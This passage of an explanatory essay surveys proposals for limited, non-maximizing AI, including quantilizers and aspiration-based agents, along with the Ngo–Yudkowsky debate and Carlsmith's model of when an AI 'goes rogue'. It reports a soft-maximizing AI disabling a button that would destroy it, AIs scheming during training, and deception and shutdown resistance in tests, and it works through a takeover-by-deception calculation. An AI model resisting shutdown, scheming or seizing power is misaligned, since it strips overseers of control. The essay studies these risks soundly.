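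### Picking from the best ordinary actions

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, proposed a rule that does specify how to choose. A *quantilizer* starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take each one. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction. A 0.01-quantilizer picks from the top 1 percent.

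A 0.01-quantilizer keeps the original weights within that top 1 percent, so no action becomes more than 100 times as likely as before. MIRI's *New paper: "Quantilizers"* (2015) reports that the expected harm from using one is therefore at most 100 times that of using the original distribution. Suppose one in a million ordinary ways of painting a car would cause a disaster. Even if the AI wrongly ranks all of them in the top 1 percent, the chance of disaster rises to at most 0.000001 / 0.01, or one in 10,000. A maximizer that wrongly ranked a disastrous plan first would choose it every time.

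Taylor also proved that quantilizing is the best an agent can do under this kind of limit. A commenter in *Explained simply: quantilizers* says you cannot do better if all you know about the actual harm is that the trusted distribution keeps it low on average. The same commenter describes a simpler method that is almost as good, sampling a number of actions and taking the best. With 100 samples, this too makes any action at most 100 times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution. Training chatbots on human feedback includes a related safeguard, a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

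Yudkowsky saw progress here because a quantilizer limits the chance that it will become a maximizer. If a human painter would build a maximizer one time in a billion, a 0.01-quantilizer would do so at most one time in 10 million, however high that plan scored. A satisficer has no comparable limit, because any plan that meets its threshold is acceptable, however odd.

But the limit applies to good actions as well. Suppose only one in a billion things a scientist might do would lead to a cure for a cancer. A 0.01-quantilizer would find the cure at most once in 10 million attempts. To find it reliably, the AI would have to pick from roughly the top billionth of actions, and the limit would then allow a disaster to become a billion times as likely. Yudkowsky expected a quantilizer to fall short in the long run whenever good outcomes were very improbable to begin with.

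Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers also do badly in repeated games. If an AI quantilizes afresh at each of ten steps, and each step can make an action 100 times as likely, a particular sequence of ten actions can become 100¹⁰ times as likely. The guarantee for a single step therefore provides little assurance about the whole plan. A quantilizer's safety also depends on its trusted distribution. Turner's argument applies to quantilizers that start from a uniform distribution over plans, in which a plan to seize a paint factory is as likely as a plan to buy a can of paint. In a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, a proponent of risk-averse AIs said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

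### Aspirations in place of maximization

Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research leads SatisfIA, a project that tries to avoid maximizing altogether. Its agents receive *aspirations*, ranges that certain quantities should fall into. The team gives the example of an AI that manages the climate and has to keep warming between zero and two degrees without lowering the world's GDP. The team also rejects satisficing, because a satisficer still tries to increase a quantity on the assumption that more is better, and optimizing an imperfect measure tends to make it less reliable.

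*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) gives an algorithm that is guaranteed to meet such goals on average, provided that they are achievable and the AI has an accurate model of its surroundings. Suppose the AI should bring home 10 apples on average. If it is considering an action that would bring 12, it looks for another to balance it, say one that would bring 6. It then takes the first with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3, since 2/3 × 12 + 1/3 × 6 = 10. After each step, it adjusts its target for the remaining steps to keep the overall average at 10.

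Heitzig's team acknowledges that guaranteeing only an average outcome is weak, since an AI told to restore the pre-industrial temperature could meet that target on average by choosing at random, with suitable odds, between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. But many policies can meet the same aspiration, and the team wants to use that freedom to choose safer ones. The AI might avoid situations in which a malfunction would let it throw its surroundings into disorder, or stay close to what people usually do. Dima and colleagues advise against maximizing these safety measures as well.

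The project has not tried to solve the self-modification problem. In *Aspiration-based designs*, Jacobs, Heitzig and colleagues (2024) note that an AI might cause other agents to maximize on its behalf. They connect this issue with reflective stability and leave it outside the project's scope. Their working assumption is that engineers must hard-code the core decision algorithm rather than let it emerge through training. This rules out an AI that consists of one large neural network, and it assumes that the hard-coded part stays as written, which Yudkowsky doubts.

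Heitzig's more recent work allows some maximizing. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) tests an AI that "softly maximizes" a measure of human power in a gridworld, a small simulated environment, and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) develops the theory. The measure depends on how many different goals people can achieve. Someone who can achieve any one of eight goals for certain has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of power. The AI chooses each action with a probability proportional to 2^(βQ), where Q is a measure in bits of the long-term human power it expects to follow. If Q is one bit higher for one action than for another, the AI is twice as likely to choose it when β is 1, and 1,024 times as likely when β is 10.

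So β adjusts how mildly the AI optimizes, much like the setting Yudkowsky wanted. Heitzig and Potham keep β limited because their measure will almost certainly miss some important aspects of power. In their analysis, an AI whose user gives the wrong order 10 percent of the time would ask for confirmation once before obeying. It would usually let people pause it, but under most of the conditions they considered, it would disable a button that destroys it, because people would permanently lose its help. An AI that only softly maximizes a benevolent goal can therefore still resist being permanently switched off. Their examples also don't give the AI the option of raising β. Since it favors actions that it expects to increase human power, it would favor raising β if it expected to increase human power more that way.

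### Limits on every part of the system

In a 2022 work of online fiction, Yudkowsky set out a much more demanding idea of a limited AI. He lists the principles that an imaginary civilization, dath ilan, would follow if it had to build such an AI in a hurry. The AI's task must be bounded in space, time, and the knowledge and effort it requires. The AI must also count a 99.9 percent chance that the cauldron is full as no worse than a 99.99 percent chance.

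These limits also apply to every subtask. The AI lists ten members of a category rather than trying to list them all. It searches for a strategy until it finds an adequate one or five minutes pass. It may look for the best solution only in small formal problems that its builders understood beforehand. This would deal with the ranked list of suppliers, because even there the AI would have to take an adequate one.

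The list also suggests a floor of 0.0001 percent, or one in a million, on the probabilities that the AI considers. In the earlier car example, where each precaution removes nine tenths of the remaining risk, five precautions bring the risk down from one in ten to one in a million. Further precautions would concern risks below the floor. If the AI cannot find an adequate plan without considering such tiny probabilities, it should stop and report an error.

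Other principles restrict what the AI can build. It should not engineer a special banana, for example, if an ordinary one will do. Every machine it designs should have an off-switch, and so should any machines that those machines make. A separate part of the system should check plans for long-range effects, answering only yes or no, so that the part that makes the plans never has to reason that far ahead. An AI that followed all these rules would have little opportunity to create a maximizer, but they are not the single stable decision rule that Yudkowsky had asked for.

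He concedes in the same passage that "low impact" is much easier to name than to define mathematically. In the story, the civilization works out the theory in advance but does not build the AI just to have it ready. Its people have a saying that anyone who builds a bomb should not be surprised if it goes off, however good the safeguards. Most of the principles also assume that engineers design the AI's searches one by one, whereas today's developers train a network and then try to find out how it searches.

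## Does training AIs for hard tasks make them push without limit?

Developers train a network on many tasks and keep the changes that raise its score, rather than choosing its decision rule directly. Ngo and Yudkowsky spent much of September 2021 arguing about what kind of AI this training produces when the tasks are hard.

### A theorem prover with no aims in the world

Ngo thought that AIs might come to understand far more than people do while being much less driven to pursue goals. His clearest example was an AI that learns only to prove theorems, perhaps with one system setting problems and another solving them. He expected it could far surpass human mathematicians without having any goals outside mathematics. He saw a hint of this in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which could do some reasoning but showed little sign of pursuing goals. He argued that people seek power partly because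 their ancestors constantly had to survive and compete, which a theorem prover does not have to do in training.

Yudkowsky answered that the skills overlap more than they appear to. An AI trained to drive red cars can also drive blue ones, because almost everything it learns about driving applies to both. Developers might get it to refuse to drive blue cars, but it would still be able to. He thought proving theorems and manipulating people were related in a similar way, though less obviously. Human mathematicians use brains that evolved for chipping stone handaxes and outwitting rivals, and they pursue subgoals in a proof as they do in other tasks.

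This is an argument about abilities, whereas Ngo was mainly talking about aims. Yudkowsky granted that a red-car AI might never drive a blue car, but he worried that nothing would stop it if it ever thought of doing so.

Yudkowsky also made an exception for mathematics. He imagined aliens who would save the world in return for a computer-readable proof of one theorem slightly beyond human reach, such as the ABC conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. He thought a "shallow" AI might find the proof by memorizing a vast number of proof patterns and searching through combinations of them. He was not sure this would work, but his model of intelligence did not rule it out. Science worried him more, because a scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world, and designing an experiment means planning for its results. An AI that only analyzed data from a particle collider it had neither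 built nor run would fall in between. But he knew of no way to save the world with theorems or collider data alone.

Ngo did not think the useful work had to be so ambitious. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, he started by observing that AIs had met several "grand challenges", including chess, with much less generality than people had expected. According to MIRI's index of the conversations, he was also optimistic about rewarding agents, probably through human feedback, for doing well on "bounded tasks".

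### Can a good planner be a limited one?

Ngo suggested that training AIs on short tasks might make them short-sighted. An AI that learned to run experiments lasting a few hours or days might lose track of what it was doing after a month, even if it reasoned well until then. Yudkowsky favored limits of this kind but doubted that they would hold beyond training. He recalled that Transformer-XL, an earlier language model, had trained on stretches of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then handled about 4,000. He would not have been surprised if that tenfold jump had been followed by a hundredfold one.

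Ngo then asked why an AI that only writes plans for people to read could not be free of "consequentialism", Yudkowsky's word for choosing actions by where they lead. Yudkowsky replied that Ngo was asking for "nonwet water". A plan that reliably achieves something hard has to anticipate obstacles and find ways around them, whoever carries it out. If an AI designs a dangerous molecule, it makes little difference whether the AI sends the design to a laboratory or a person retypes it into an email. Yudkowsky used the same phrase in November 2021 about asking systems weak enough to be safe to do world-saving work. He was talking with Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who was summarizing the debate for a newsletter, and MIRI published their discussion as *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022).

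Soares illustrated the point by comparing a good plan to a laser, in which all the light travels in step. A bad plan works against itself, for example by trading five oranges for two apples and then the two apples for four oranges, which wastes an orange. Removing such waste makes a plan better at hitting its target, whatever the target is. A good plan also has to correct for disturbances, much as a laser beam would need refocusing in fog. But an operator who switches the AI off is a disturbance too, so designers want a plan that corrects for every kind of interference except their own. Yudkowsky told Shah that he considered this exception "anti-natural". He applied the term to mild optimization too, though he allowed that some anti-natural properties might be less unnatural than others.

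The laser comparison supports persistence better than it supports unlimited demands. An AI with a plan to paint one car could work around a broken spray gun, a power cut and a strike at the paint shop, and then stop when the car was painted. To conclude that an AI would never finish, one has to assume something more about its goal, for example that it resembles the broomstick's goal of becoming ever more certain that the cauldron is full.

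Yudkowsky did accept that some limited planners were possible. One would solve only hypothetical problems, describing the best plan for a situation it was not in. He thought this would be noticeably less dangerous, although training might not produce it and anyone could enter the real situation as the hypothetical one. Ngo asked whether training could at least make an AI spend 99 percent of its thinking on the problem and 1 percent on manipulating the people carrying out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that 1 percent would be lethal in an AI designing nanotechnology. When they discussed an AI that was superhuman at nanotechnology but not at understanding people, he said, "Perhaps, but not by default."

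Yudkowsky said "by default" because he was predicting which kind of AI developers would happen to find first. When Ngo wrote in a summary that an AI able to solve such problems "will need" a very general search, Yudkowsky objected that very few things are necessary in every possible design.

### What does the theory predict?

Ngo was not convinced that "consequentialism" was a precise enough idea to support such a prediction. He compared it to the investor George Soros's theory of reflexivity, which can be made to fit many events but is too loosely defined to forecast them reliably. When he and Yudkowsky returned to the subject, Ngo asked what expected utility theory had successfully predicted in advance.

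Yudkowsky said that most of its predictions look like common sense because people already know the results. For example, if a regulation stops people from making money in one way, they look for another. He thought the Apollo program was stronger evidence, since people had evolved to survive on the savanna and yet had gone to the moon. He also predicted that if developers train a large network until it solves many novel problems, it will tend to give weights to outcomes and to the paths that lead to them, and multiply these weights when it divides limited resources among competing plans.

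Ngo replied that clever people had often overestimated how well an elegant theory fitted data they had already seen, and that advance predictions were the best protection against this. In a later comment, Yudkowsky said that Ngo was holding the theory to the wrong standard. He argued that Newton's theory of gravity predicted the existence of Neptune, but nobody expects probability theory to make that kind of prediction. He said the right question was how we know that a real system comes close to the abstraction.

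That is a fair defense of the mathematics, but he and Ngo disagreed about whether trained AIs will come close to the abstraction. Even if his forecast came true, the AIs' wants could still have limits, since an AI that wanted one pink car could weigh outcomes and probabilities exactly as he described.

In 2008 Yudkowsky argued at length that AIs would become much more powerful by improving themselves, but AI then advanced rapidly through larger networks and more computing power instead. Yudkowsky thought his argument still held for the situation it described, though he agreed that something else had happened first. Ngo thought the same could happen with Yudkowsky's argument about consequentialism.

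### Theorem provers since 2021

An early test of these views came in July 2025, when general language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The models wrote their proofs in ordinary language, and graders gave both gold-medal scores.

These results fit Ngo's view that AIs could become very good at mathematics without taking over the world. They also count against a forecast Yudkowsky made in the same conversation. He suspected that just making networks like GPT-3 larger would not produce a true general AI, because they relied on so many memorized shallow patterns. Soares, who held a similar view, admitted that he had already been surprised by how much shallow patterns could do.

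But the AIs that solved these problems are the leading developers' general models, which also write software, use computers and work toward goals for hours at a time. Ngo imagined AI mathematicians that would know little besides mathematics. The models' range of skills fits Yudkowsky's claim that the abilities develop together, but it is weak evidence, because companies wanted general models and trained them on all these things. Nobody needed to find out whether an AI that could only prove theorems would have done as well.

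His concession about the ABC conjecture also makes the results harder to interpret. If these models are shallow in his sense, their proofs fit his concession that a shallow system might reach a hard theorem, but they can also do much else. If they are deep, AIs with deep problem-solving abilities have been in use for some time without seizing control. He could reply that they are not yet deep enough, which may be true, but in 2021 he gave no threshold that anyone could now check. The closest the conversation came to a test was giving an AI a problem slightly unlike those it trained on and seeing whether it failed. The Olympiad sets new problems every year, so these models' scores suggest that they would often pass.

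### Would trained laziness last?

By 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares were also making a commercial argument. In *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, part of the supplement to their book, they write that some AIs have been a bit lazy and that AI companies retrained them to push harder. Developing a new medicine takes initiative and perseverance, so they expect companies to train for more of both. They also doubt that human laziness is a good model for AIs. Many people who seem lazy perk up during a board game and grab all the resources they can, and few of them have had an easy way to make a billion dollars.

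Companies could still decide that safety was worth the lost income, and penalize an AI whenever it does more than a problem requires or persists too long. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this to be only a "surface patch". The AI might talk like an easily satisfied person, and some of its laziness might be real, but they do not expect that laziness to last in an AI that developers had pushed until it could cure cancer.

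MIRI says its central reason is that "push on reality" in some direction is a simpler and more stable structure for planning than pushing a little, but not too much, without building anything else that pushes harder. If they are right, training will tend to produce the simpler structure first, and that structure will hold up better when the AI meets new situations or changes itself.

This is a conjecture. They support it by saying that the same lesson keeps recurring in research on the problem, and they describe their analogies about lazy people as simplified versions of a reason that is harder to convey. Yudkowsky similarly reported in 2021 that MIRI and visitors to its workshops had tried and failed to find a form of expected utility that would let an AI accept being shut down without also trying to cause the shutdown. That failure is some evidence that the problem is hard for people working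 with equations. It is weaker evidence about what a network can learn from millions of examples, and nobody has measured how simple either structure is inside a network. The comparison also depends on which modest rule one chooses, since "Do the next step of the instructions, then stop" is fairly short too.

Shah and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether an AI that learns to behave well on tasks where it is too weak to do harm would keep behaving well on more dangerous ones. Yudkowsky expected its problem-solving to carry over but not its willingness to accept correction. Shah turned the car example around, saying nobody would believe that a robot trained only on blue cars was bound to drive red ones badly, and asked why good behavior should fail to carry over. Yudkowsky pointed to the laser argument and said that effective planning itself works against accepting correction. Shah saw no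 strong reason to expect either success or failure. He also expected AIs' rules of thumb to become gradually less shallow, whereas he took Yudkowsky to expect a sharper change once AIs began to plan in earnest.

### How current models behave

An AI that steals a can of paint to finish the pink car has cheated, but it may be content once the car is pink. Most evidence about current models concerns this kind of cheating, which is different from wanting more and more paint.

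Good behavior in a test is also hard to interpret, because a model that never cheated would get the same score whether it had a lasting disposition to play fair or only the kind of surface patch that Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

Roland Pihlakas and colleagues (2025) tested the question of limits more directly. They gave language models tasks in which some quantity had to stay near a target level, as a thermostat keeps a house near a set temperature, and found that the models sometimes drifted into pushing it up without limit. This is a reason to worry that stating a limit is not enough, but it does not show that the models valued the excess or would have sought resources outside the task.

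Many developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. One hypothesis is that more varied reinforcement learning favors strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward. This resembles Yudkowsky's argument that one general pattern can beat many special ones. But even if the hypothesis is right, varied training does not necessarily make AIs insatiable, because an AI that sought reward might be easy to satisfy, as Redwood's satiation proposal assumes.

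### Carlsmith's reply

Even if AIs end up with strange wants, they might still refuse to act on them in dangerous ways. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote his reply to the book, thinks Yudkowsky and Soares put too much weight on what an AI wants in the long run. He accepts that an AI which optimizes the whole future for slightly wrong values would probably leave people with nothing they cared about. He thinks developers should instead aim for AIs that follow instructions and turn down "rogue" options, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power.

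In Carlsmith's account, four features of an AI's motives affect whether it goes rogue. *Satisfaction* is how happy it is with the best option that does not involve going rogue. *Inhibition* is how averse it is to particular ways of going rogue, such as lying. *Failure aversion* is how much it wants to avoid the results of a failed attempt, and *ambition* is how much it wants the power that success would bring.

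Suppose an AI's best cooperative option is worth 0.9 to it, control of the world is worth 1, and a failed takeover is worth 0. If success is certain and the AI has no inhibitions, it takes over. If it counts deceiving its operators as a loss of 0.2, a takeover by deception is worth only 0.8, and it cooperates. The AI still has some use for more power, so Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about insatiable wants may be entirely correct about it. Carlsmith says their mistake is to assume that takeover has effectively no downside for the AI, so that the slightest ambition is enough to motivate it. He thinks this assumption is especially doubtful for AIs of intermediate ability, whose operators can still block many routes to power.

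He also questions how much ambition training would produce. Companies may want AIs that plan for years, but he sees no strong commercial reason to build one that cares about all the galaxies for the rest of time. For jobs such as watching other AIs for suspicious behavior, an AI that cares only about the near term might be enough. An AI could also pursue a distant result only because it was instructed to, without caring about the result itself. It would then have no reason to protect the project from a change of instructions.

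Carlsmith thinks such motives can tolerate mistakes. Image classifiers don't recognize cats quite as humans do, and a specially altered picture can fool them, but they still recognize most new pictures of cats correctly. Recognizing a cat requires a less exact concept of cats than producing the most catlike image possible. Similarly, an AI with a slightly odd concept of honesty might still filter out the dishonest options that matter, then choose among the rest on other grounds. He says nobody has given a good argument that small errors in such a filter usually lead to catastrophe.

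Carlsmith describes several weaknesses in his proposal. An AI that will not lie may find a way to take over without lying, a problem known as the "nearest unblocked neighbor". In the example above, a route that involved no deception would again be worth 1, and the AI would choose it. The inhibition may also be too weak. If control of the world were worth 1,000 to the AI, the same loss of 0.2 would deter it only while its chance of success was below 0.11 percent. Making the prohibition absolute could leave the AI too cautious to be useful. He is also very worried about scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training because it is waiting for a better opportunity. When he wrote, he had not seen AIs go rogue in pursuit of especially alien long-term goals. The deception and resistance to shutdown in tests mostly served recognizable purposes, such as finishing the task, but he warned that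 this could change fast.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that such restraint would survive at superintelligence. In a passage Carlsmith quotes from their supplement, they grant that today's AIs may only occasionally meet situations radically unlike their training. They say a superintelligence would meet them constantly, because it would be smarter and have more options. Having more options would also make it more likely to find one its inhibitions did not cover. Carlsmith replies that developers might raise an AI's abilities only while it has no dangerous options, then test and retrain it at that level before giving it more freedom. Its situation would then change less, though at some point it would still have dangerous options for the first time.

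Carlsmith does not want to rely on this for long. He calls it extremely dangerous to depend on AIs with strange motives to refuse power once they are smarter than people. He hopes that less capable AIs will help researchers find a more controllable way to build their successors.
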